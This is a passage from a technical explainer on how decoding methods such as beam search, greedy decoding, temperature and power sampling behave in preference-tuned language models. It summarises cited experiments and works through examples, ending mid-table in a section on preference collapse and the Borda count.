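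The left side is what a reward-guided search would maximize: the penalized reward so far plus the value of the text reached. On the right, V(s₀) depends only on the prompt, so the ranking depends only on the tuned model's log-probability. (The paper prints a minus sign before V(s₀), which doesn't affect the ranking.)

The example of a pet for a small flat shows the cancellation at β = 1. The value is 0.58 at the prompt and 0.85 after "A". "A" earns no reward, but its log-probability rises by the difference, 0.27, which takes its probability from 0.60 to 0.79. "Hamster" then earns a reward of 1.0 while the value drops from 0.85 to zero, so its log-probability rises by 0.15. The 0.85 cancels when the two gains are added, leaving 0.42, which is the reward of 1.0 minus the prompt's value of 0.58.

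An ideal tuned model needs no separate value model to guide a search, because its probabilities already reflect what may follow. But the search maximizes the penalized reward, not the reward alone, and the result is exact only for the ideal model.

### How beam search can miss a good mode

Even with an ideal model, beam search may return a poor response, because V reflects an average over continuations rather than the best one. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, which works as follows for responses made up of 40 yes-or-no choices.

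The reference model makes each choice uniformly at random. A response that begins with "yes" gets a reward of 0.5, whatever follows. A response that begins with "no" gets a reward of 1 if its last 20 choices are all "no", and 0 otherwise. β is about 0.04, low enough to make each response with a reward of 1 about 524,000 times as probable as each response with a reward of 0.5.

The best responses all begin with "no", but only about one in a million continuations after "no" receive the full reward. Even with β this low, the average over continuations is about twice as high for "yes" as for "no", and the same pattern holds for the first 20 choices. The reference model gives all choices equal probability, so ranking partial responses by value is the same here as ranking them by the tuned model's probability.

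Beam search with a width of 5 drops its last remaining response beginning with "no" at the fourth choice, and its final output has a reward of 0.5. The beam would have to be wider than 524,288 to guarantee keeping one of those responses. Random samples from the same ideal model have an average reward of about 0.67.

The example is artificial, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search does better than sampling in other cases. They also show that beam search would find the best response if its guide scored each partial response by the highest reward still attainable from it. In practice, developers usually estimate the average reward instead, because they can estimate it from samples.

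Beam search can therefore return a poor output even when the mode is good. In this example, search errors cause it to miss a good mode, whereas in translation they kept users from seeing a bad one.

### Beam width and overlong summaries

To test likelihood search in practice, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO to summarize Reddit posts, using three values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries that human raters had preferred. Searching with a beam of 5 instead of 1 raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points. With 256 posts, the standard error of each win rate is about 3 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

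With more than 5 beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so quality may have declined more than the win rates show.

Rafailov and colleagues take the length as a sign of reward over-optimization, in which a search finds text that scores well because of errors in the learned reward. Raters often choose the longer of two responses, so a DPO model may learn to reward length itself, and a wider search would then find text that scores well because it is long.

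Another possibility is that the mode was already bad before tuning, as in translation, but is now too long instead of empty. Quality rises and then falls as the beam widens, as in untuned translation models. Language models are also prone to repetition. Once a text starts to loop, each further repeat can be so predictable that it barely lowers the text's probability.

The direction of the change suggests over-optimization. The modes of untuned models tend to be too short, so if wider beams now produce longer text, tuning has probably made the model less likely to stop. But the search's scoring method could also be responsible. By default, common beam search software divides a candidate's log-probability by its length. If the search did this, the summaries could have grown longer without any error in the learned reward.

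The two explanations also overlap, because an ideal DPO model's log-probability is its penalized reward divided by β, plus a constant. They differ in whether the error comes from the reward or from the reference model. Running beam search on the reference model at the same widths would help separate them. If its summaries also grow longer, the fault was there before tuning. If over-optimization is the cause, the overlong summaries should also have a high implicit reward, which a fault inherited from the reference model would not require.

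### Later results on chat models

A later test on chat showed neither the gain from 5 beams nor the decline with more. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on three preference datasets and scored its beam search outputs with reward models. The scores varied slightly with the number of beams, but wider beams didn't meaningfully improve them on any dataset. In an earlier comparison by Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, beam search scored 0.5 points below greedy decoding on Llama chat models.

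This could be because a summary has a fairly predictable length and content, while an open-ended chat request allows answers of any length. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, recommends beam search for tasks of predictable length and considers it less suitable for dialogue. It also warns that beam search tends to produce repetitive text.

Berdoz and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on the cause of the decline. They ran beam search on the log-ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the reference model's, which is the implicit reward without the factor β, and considered only tokens that were plausible under the tuned model. This time the scores fell rapidly as the beam widened. When they used the log-ratio only at uncertain steps and the tuned model's own probabilities elsewhere, wider beams became useful.

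Output quality fell quickly when the search maximized implicit reward alone, but stayed roughly level when it maximized the tuned model's probability, which also includes the reference model's contribution. This result fits the over-optimization account and suggests that the reference model's contribution protects against errors in the learned reward. It is indirect evidence about the Reddit summaries, because the model, task and judge were all different.

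### Searching over reasoning steps

Beam search can also compare whole steps of reasoning instead of single tokens. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested this with three instruction-tuned models on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. With a beam of width k, the model samples k versions of the next step for each of its k partial solutions, and the search keeps the k best of the k² candidates.

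One method scored candidates by the model's own perplexity, a measure of the average probability per token, and so favoured reasoning to which the model assigned high probability. The other used a process reward model, a separate network trained to estimate whether each step is correct.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Change at width 4, own perplexity | Change at width 4, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
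| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 71.7% | Within 0.1 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 59.2% | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 42.3% | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

Searching for more probable reasoning didn't help one model and reduced accuracy for the other two, while the same search with a better scoring function helped all three. Perplexity averages over tokens, so the higher total probability of short outputs can't explain the drops in accuracy.

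Dalal and colleagues blame noise in the score. Suppose one of n candidates is correct, its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The search picks the highest score, so the correct candidate has to beat the luckiest of its n − 1 rivals. That rival's error averages about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). The search should help as long as this is less than Δ, which means that n is at most about

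$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2}.$$

If Δ is twice σ, the limit is about 8 candidates, which allows a beam of width 2 but not 3. If Δ is half σ, the limit is about 2, and no beam is safe. Raising the ratio of Δ to σ from 2 to 3 lifts the limit to about 91, so a modest improvement in the score allows a much wider search.

The formula is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that only one candidate is correct, and it counts a failure whenever any wrong candidate scores higher, even though the beam keeps k candidates. It also assumes that errors are independent and random. If a model always gives the empty response too much probability, the error is systematic, and a wide search will find that response every time.

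A language model can also score partial responses. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge model used a written rubric to rate how promising each partial answer to an open-ended question was. Results improved in every setting as the search grew from 4 continuations per step with 1 kept to 20 with 5 kept. Most of these searches beat ordinary generation, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse with search on one set of science questions, especially when the search was small.

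### Beam search in tuned translation models

Much of the evidence that narrow beams work well for translators built on language models comes from models tuned on demonstrations, such as TowerInstruct 7B and the tuned Llama 3 8B in *Beyond Decoder-only*. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, widening the beam from 1 to 7 in Tower+ 9B, a more recent translator, raised the probability of the output most for languages that Tower+ doesn't officially support. So greedy decoding probably falls furthest short of the mode in those languages.

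Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, trained models to make better translations more probable. For each source sentence, they collected 16 translations and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They trained the model to increase the correlation between its log-probabilities and those scores, and to imitate the best translation. They compared the result with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a preference-tuning method that trains on only the best and worst translations of each sentence. The table gives average scores over nine target languages on XCOMET, another automatic quality measure. All outputs come from beam search with a beam size of 5.

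| Model size | Tuned on demonstrations | CPO | Trained for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 85.5 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| 13 billion parameters | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 |

CPO improved the beam search output at both sizes, and training for correlation improved it further. A better model would also produce better samples, so these scores don't isolate the effect of searching. A comparison on a third model, TowerInstruct-Mistral 7B, comes closer. Before the extra training, beam search with a beam of 5 gave worse translations than drawing 10 samples and keeping the one that a quality model scored highest. Afterwards, the same beam search did about as well as keeping the best of 100 samples.

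Human raters confirmed the improvement in that model's beam search output. On 200 translations from English into Chinese, they scored the retrained model higher on 106 and lower on 32, with 62 ties.

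## Greedy decoding against sampling

People who use a chat model usually see a greedy response or a sample, and rarely the model's most probable output or the result of a beam search. Preference tuning makes greedy responses and samples more alike, because it leaves fewer plausible tokens at each step.

### How much tuning narrows the choice

*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured the average entropy of the next-token probabilities in Llama 2 7B and in its chat version. Lower entropy means fewer tokens share most of the probability.

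| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 1.21 | 0.39 |
| Wikinews (news articles to continue) | 2.37 | 0.52 |

The choice of decoding method mattered less with the chat model than with the untuned model. Of the 14 methods that Shi and colleagues compared on MBPP, the best solved 21.2% of the tasks with the untuned model and the worst solved 7.8%. With the chat model, the best solved 21.6% and the worst 16.0%. The differences also shrank on most other datasets, though not on two summarization sets.

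They also give reasons other than lower entropy. The chat model repeats itself less under greedy decoding and organizes its answers more, often as lists of points. The change in repetition shows up in the Wikinews scores on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing. Greedy decoding scored 40 with the untuned model and 58 with the chat model, while temperature sampling fell from 95 to 84.

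Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express the same narrowing as a branching factor, the effective number of next tokens open to the model at each step. For responses of N tokens with total entropy H (in nats), it is

$$B = e^{H/N}.$$

A model that always chose evenly among three tokens would have a branching factor of 3. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models that Yang and colleagues tested, tuning typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5. The drop was largest in the first few tokens, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. They suggest that tuned models start with stock words such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the untuned model could already write. As evidence, they had a small tuned model supply single words wherever an untuned 70-billion-parameter model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early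 in the response, and the large model's branching factor fell soon afterwards.

Preference tuning accounts for only part of the narrowing. In one public training pipeline, the branching factor on story writing fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after training on demonstrations, then to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, training on demonstrations lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. DPO had the larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter version, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for demonstrations.

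Loose sampling settings do less harm when a model's output distribution is narrow. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions, first at a temperature of 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 0.9, then at a temperature of 1 with no restriction on which tokens could be sampled.

| Model | Mild sampling | Unrestricted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% |
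| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% |

The two 70-billion-parameter models were almost equally accurate under mild sampling, so tuning had added little to the model's best accuracy. It mainly reduced the accuracy lost under unrestricted sampling. The smaller tuned model still lost a fifth of its accuracy, so decoding settings can still matter after tuning.

### Agreement between greedy output and samples

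When a model's samples nearly always give the same answer as its greedy output, the two have similar average quality, whether that answer is good or bad. If a sample matches the greedy answer with probability p, and quality is scored from 0 to 1, the two averages can differ by at most 1 − p.

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and raters prefer B. Greedy decoding always returns A, while sampling returns B 40% of the time. If tuning sharpens the split to 0.95 and 0.05 without correcting the order, samples match the greedy output 95% of the time instead of 60%, but return B only 5% of the time. If tuning also corrected the order, greedy decoding would always return B and sampling would return it 95% of the time. Entropy falls by the same amount in both cases, so it can't show whether tuning corrected the order. Sharpening also makes minority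 answers rarer, which matters when raters disagree.

A model with a low branching factor can still word a response in many ways. At a branching factor of 1.2, a model has the equivalent of 1.2^100, or about 83 million, equally likely responses of 100 tokens. Its samples may all make the same points but almost never match the greedy response word for word.

### Greedy decoding against temperature 1

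Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1 on seven chat models. Besides AlpacaEval and GSM8K, they used Arena-Hard, which has 500 demanding and mostly technical requests, and HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems scored by running tests on the answers. They drew 16 samples per prompt on the chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and 128 on GSM8K and HumanEval. The table gives the greedy score first, then the average score of the samples.

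| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.6 / 50.1 | 80.1 / 75.2 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.8 / 29.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 |
| Yi 1.5 34B Chat | 34.9 / 35.0 | 42.8 / 40.9 | 85.4 / 81.7 | 64.6 / 49.3 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 18.2 / 19.1 | 23.7 / 16.1 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 15.4 / 13.0 | 12.5 / 12.6 | 45.9 / 42.0 | 37.8 / 25.9 |

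Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on mathematics and code for every model, including two smaller Yi models not shown here. It also scored higher on Arena-Hard for all but Mistral. On AlpacaEval, sampling scored higher for six of the seven models, and Song and colleagues treat this benchmark as the exception to the general advantage of greedy decoding.

The evidence for that exception is weak. Llama 3's gain of 2.4 points is nearly three times the standard deviation between its sampling runs, so it is probably real for these prompts. But no other model gained more than 1 point, and Mistral lost 2.4. Sampling was ahead by an average of 0.4 points across the seven models, so the two methods roughly tied on AlpacaEval.

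Unrestricted sampling at temperature 1 is also more random than what most chat systems use. Shi and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 on Llama 2 7B Chat and reported the best one for each dataset. At those temperatures, sampling scored slightly higher than greedy decoding on AlpacaEval (77.8% against 76.4%), GSM8K (25.5% against 24.8%) and HumanEval (14.6% against 12.8%). Picking the best of nine settings gives sampling an unfair advantage, and the HumanEval gap is only three problems. Still, these results suggest that much of the damage in Song and colleagues' experiment came from the high temperature rather than from randomness itself.

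Song and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had been further tuned with DPO and related preference-tuning methods. Scores on AlpacaEval, GSM8K, HumanEval and a multiple-choice test varied less between sampling runs, but the average score did not always improve.

### Open-ended requests and single right answers

One wrong token can break a program or a calculation. If each token of a 100-token program has a 0.5% chance of being an error that breaks it, only about 61% of samples will run. Greedy decoding avoids most of these errors, just as the mode of the 100-word stories has no misspellings. Sampling is less risky for film recommendations, where an unusual word or a different choice of film usually does no harm.

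When a model's most probable solution is wrong, greedy decoding fails every time, while sampling sometimes finds the right one. This may explain why Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 47.8% on the multiple-choice test with greedy decoding and 50.7% with sampling.

Song and colleagues offer two reasons why AlpacaEval differs from Arena-Hard. Half of AlpacaEval's prompts ask for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's involve coding and debugging, and AlpacaEval's prompts are also easier. We can partly check these reasons against their results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, because they report scores by type of task. The greedy score again comes first.

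| Type of task | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Yi 1.5 6B Chat | Qwen2 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 42.2 / 42.4 | 32.1 / 32.1 | 39.6 / 31.4 |
| Information and advice | 39.0 / 37.4 | 32.5 / 30.2 | 40.3 / 32.2 |
| Coding and debugging | 24.1 / 16.0 | 16.7 / 12.8 | 26.3 / 15.5 |

For each model, greedy decoding's lead was largest on code. For Llama 3 and Yi, the lead disappeared on creative tasks, as the explanation predicts. But greedy decoding also did better on requests for information and advice, which make up half of AlpacaEval, so task type can't fully explain the lead. Prompt difficulty may explain the rest. Qwen2 scored about 8 points lower with sampling even on creative tasks, which suggests that sampling from it at temperature 1 picks too many poor tokens for any kind of writing.

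A response can also reach the correct final answer through bad reasoning. Song and colleagues illustrate the advantage of greedy decoding with a GSM8K problem about a boy who has paid $60 for ten karate classes. The problem asks how many he can miss while keeping the cost at or below $10 per class attended. Qwen2's greedy response gave the right answer, 4, while 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. But the greedy response subtracted the price of a class, $6, from the number of classes, 10. The correct solution divides $60 by $10 to get six classes attended, then subtracts that from 10. The greedy response was right only because the price per class in dollars happens to equal the number of classes attended.

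### Token temperature and whole-response powers

Lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately. A different method, power sampling, sharpens the probabilities of complete responses. It aims to draw each response with probability

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this differs from sampling at a temperature of 1/α, although people often assume the two are the same. The responses about a pet for a small flat show the difference at α = 2 (a temperature of 0.5).

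| Response | Original probability | Temperature 0.5 | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| A hamster | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| A budgie | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Fish | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Fish perhaps | 0.04 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Lowering the token temperature makes "A" more likely because it is the more probable first token, even though its probability later splits three ways. Whole-response sharpening squares the probability of each complete response before adding up those that begin with "A", so the split lowers the total for "A". As α grows, power sampling therefore approaches the mode, "Fish", and not the greedy response, "A cat".

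*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* gives the exact size of this difference. For two possible next tokens a and b,

$$\frac{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b \text{ under the power}}{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b \text{ under temperature}} = e^{-(\alpha-1)\,(H_\alpha(a) - H_\alpha(b))},$$

where H_α(a) is the Rényi entropy of order α of what may follow a, a measure of how widely the continuations spread. In the example, it is 1.06 after "A" and 0.20 after "Fish", so the power multiplies the odds of "A" by about 0.42 relative to temperature. Those odds are 2.25 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 under the power. To compute the correction exactly, a decoder would have to know the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is why a cheap change to the next-token probabilities can't reproduce power sampling.

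### When sharpening helps

Sharpening can make a model give its most probable answer reliably. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) points out that a model may give the correct answer more probability than any single wrong answer and still usually sample a wrong one. But if the good answer has many wordings, sharpening whole responses can make that answer less likely. The first row below has one correct answer with a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong ones with 0.1 each. The second row uses the earlier example of a good answer with 1,000 phrasings and a fixed refusal with a probability of 0.05. When α is above 1, it ignores the remaining probability, which is spread thinly over other responses.

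| Share of samples that are good | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, seven wrong ones | 30% | 56% | 92% |
| 1,000 good phrasings, one refusal | 80% | 20% | under 0.01% |

Lowering the token temperature would help in the second case if the first token distinguished the good answer from the refusal. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the good answer would become 256 to 1.

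The theory in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* gives a general condition. The average reward changes with α at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\alpha}[r(x,y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\alpha}\big(r(x,y),\, \log \pi(y \mid x)\big).$$

A little more sharpening therefore helps exactly when better responses tend to be more probable. In a test with artificial rewards on mathematics problems, the gain from power sampling rose roughly in line with this covariance. The covariance is computed under the already sharpened distribution, so it can change sign as α grows. A rare refusal hardly affects it at first, but affects it more as sharpening makes the refusal more probable.

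The same work shows that the power distribution is the optimum of the RLHF objective when the reward is the model's own log-probability, with α = 1 + 1/β. No rater's judgment enters into it. Applied to an ideal preference-tuned model, it gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x)^\alpha \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^\alpha \, e^{\alpha r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Raising each response's probability to a power greater than 1 strengthens the reference model's tendencies and the learned reward by the same factor, so the responses stay in the same order. Lowering β during training strengthens only the reward, so it can change the order.

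### Power sampling in practice

There are too many possible responses to add up all their probabilities, so Karan and Du use an approximation called Metropolis-Hastings. Their program extends a response by a block of 192 tokens, then repeatedly picks a random earlier position and rewrites the text from there. It always keeps a new version that is favourable enough under the power distribution, and otherwise keeps it with a probability that depends on how the two versions compare. With α = 4 and ten rewrites per block, this generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

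| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low token temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | 7.1% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, AlpacaEval | 14.8% | 18.2% | 17.7% |

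On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, power sampling brought the untuned Qwen2.5 7B close to the 74.0% that the same model reached after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The AlpacaEval results are more relevant to preferences. On that benchmark, power sampling helped the untuned model a little, but for Phi-3.5, the only instruction-tuned model in the table, it did no better than a low token temperature.

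Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) later disputed the explanation for these gains in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They found that existing samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Long continuations differ so much in log probability that, as α grows, Karan and Du's method accepts almost only more probable text. A faster method, Power-SMC, develops many partial responses in parallel and copies the promising ones. In a run with 64 partial responses, the final set had only six distinct beginnings.

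Talwar and colleagues therefore compared Power-SMC with a simple selection rule. They sampled 16 responses at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. They also trained a model to match the power distribution directly, with α = 4. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

| Model | Low token temperature | Power-SMC | Plain selection | Trained to match the power |
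|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (untuned) | 63.1% | 70.6% | 70.0% | Responses became too short |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 75.4% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 41.7% | 46.6% | 45.6% | 43.6% |

Plain selection nearly matched Power-SMC, so the gains seem to come from selecting probable text rather than from sampling the power distribution accurately. The last column is better evidence about the mode, because sharpening with a high α moves a model towards it. The untuned model collapsed into overly short responses, much as exact search returned empty ones. The instruct version did not collapse this way, and it gave the best results of any method on MATH500 and a set of graduate-level science questions. Talwar and colleagues suggest that chat training teaches a model how long an answer should be.

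This is encouraging for tuned models, but it doesn't show that their modes are good. An α of 4 is still some way from the mode, and the test covered only two instruct models on questions with checkable answers. The training also used only the model's own samples, so like reinforcement learning, it could easily miss a useless response that the model almost never writes.

High probability per token is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* reports that an untuned mathematics model gave its own text a higher average log-probability per token at temperature 0.25 than under power sampling (−0.061 against −0.077), but was less accurate (68.3% against 71.4%). Sharpening can also remove the variety that majority voting and similar methods rely on, and *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) tries to resolve this conflict.

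### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and at low temperatures they may repeat the same text until they reach the length limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

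All the models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperatures. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger teacher model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the researchers conclude that errors in learning are a major cause of looping.

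They propose two ways in which such errors produce loops. In the first, the student can't tell which of several steps is the right one. Suppose the teacher takes the right step with probability 0.7 and restates something earlier with probability 0.3. If five candidate steps look alike to the student, it gives each of them 0.7/5 = 0.14, but still gives the restatement 0.3. Greedy decoding then restates every time. The arithmetic is the same as for the refusal that is more probable than any single phrasing of a good answer, but here the student's confusion splits the probability.

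On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to form a two-letter word from a pair of letters. QwQ-32B, given the text up to the start of the loop, moved on even with greedy decoding.

The second cause is that small errors persist. In an artificial task, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model to find a goal at the end of one of five paths. Whenever it returned to the start, it should have given all five paths equal probability, but it gave some slightly more than others, and these errors changed little between visits. Greedy decoding therefore kept retrying the same paths and found the goal 44% of the time. With sampling at the temperatures tested, the model found it about 99% of the time.

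Loops also reinforce themselves. In another artificial experiment, adding looping examples to 0.1% of the training data made each repetition raise the probability of the next.

Raising the temperature breaks many loops without correcting the learning errors. In a version of the path task where the right path was hard to learn, responses at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The OpenThinker3 models also wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B, even at temperatures where they had mostly stopped looping.

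These loops show that greedy decoding can fail badly, but they don't show what preference tuning does, because the comparison doesn't isolate training on raters' choices. Most of the reasoning models had learned by imitating a teacher's reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also had some reinforcement learning, and it looped about as often as the version without it. Ordinary instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-4 families hardly looped on the same problems, even though Pipis and colleagues used a looser definition of a loop for them. But those models write shorter responses and learned from different data, so preference tuning may not be the reason. Greedy decoding also chooses one token at a time, so a loop it produces may not be the model's most probable output.

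### Temperatures that developers recommend

Developers of open reasoning models mostly advise against greedy decoding. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) says they usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, with 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and 1 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. According to Pipis and colleagues, most developers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops.

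Developers of closed models also limit which decoding methods their customers can use. In 2024, Shi and colleagues noted that the APIs for ChatGPT and GPT-4 offered only temperature and nucleus sampling. Customers could approximate greedy decoding with a very low temperature, but had no setting for beam search.

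## Whether samples reflect the spread of raters' preferences

When raters disagree, no single response can match all their preferences, but a model's samples could split in the same proportions as the raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer style A and 40% prefer style B, and each style has only one possible response. By the pairwise odds formula, the ideal tuned model's odds of A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/β).

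| β | Samples in style A, reference model indifferent | Samples in style A, reference model favours B by 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 23% |
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the reference model gives both styles equal probability, samples match the raters' 60/40 split only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, style B almost disappears from the samples, even though the reward represents the votes perfectly. If the reference model instead produces B four times as often as A, a β of about 0.23 would match the split, but a prompt with different votes would need a different β.

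### Preference collapse and a penalty that matches the votes

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use "preference collapse" to mean the near-total loss of minority preferences. If training has no penalty for moving away from the reference model, a 51% majority is enough to cause collapse, because always giving the majority's response earns the highest average reward. Even with the penalty, collapse can occur if the reference model gives one of two responses nearly all of their combined probability.

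Such lopsided pairs are common. When Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt, the reference model often gave one a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with the log of the tuned model's own probability:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y\mid x)\big], \qquad\text{with optimum}\qquad \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

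The new term rewards entropy, and the reference model no longer affects the result, so styles A and B get 60% and 40% whatever their probabilities were before tuning. Xiao and colleagues prove that the only other penalties with this property are variants of this one with added terms that don't change the optimum.

But the reference model also keeps the trained model from writing nonsense. OPT-1.3B, one of the two models Xiao and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. Without the reference model, a good answer with a reward 20 points higher than each nonsense string's would be only about 500 million times as probable as any one of them, so nearly every sample would be nonsense. OPT trained this way did fail to write natural text. They therefore apply the new penalty only to responses above a threshold probability under the reference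 model, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

They measured how far each model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses diverged from the reward model's preferences, with zero as a perfect match. At β = 1, the modified penalty lowered this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, and the lowest divergence for OPT fell from 1.16 to 0.68. Much of the gap remained, and the target was a reward model's preferences rather than people's. The average length of Llama's responses also grew from 108 tokens to 254.

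A model that perfectly matches raters' preferences between individual responses may still not match their split between styles. If style A has 1,000 equally good wordings, style B has 10, and each A wording is 1.5 times as probable as each B wording, then 99.3% of samples will be in style A.

### Hidden groups and the Borda count

A reward model usually learns from the pooled votes of many people, without knowing who cast which vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to pooled votes ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. For a set of responses 𝒜, the Borda count of response a is

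$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

the average share of raters who prefer a to the responses in the set, with a comparison against itself counted as one half. The result follows from how the fit works. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins against all the others add up to its observed wins, apart from a small correction that keeps rewards finite. Predicted wins rise with reward, so the response with more wins on average gets the higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can assign any score to any response.

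Suppose three groups of raters read a blunt, a gentle and a vague comment on a poem.

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Blunt | Gentle | Vague |
| 15% | Blunt | Vague | Gentle |
| 45% | Gentle | Vague | Blunt |

The blunt comment is the first choice of 55% of raters and beats each of the others by 55% to 45%. The gentle comment loses to the blunt one but beats the vague one by 85% to 15%, so its average win share is higher. Fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to these votes, with an indifferent reference model, gives the following results:

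| Comment | First choice of | Average win share against the other two | Fitted reward | Samples at β = 1 | Samples at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 55% | 55% | 0.71 | 35% | 6% |
| Gentle | 45% | 65% | 0.99 | 47% | 94% |
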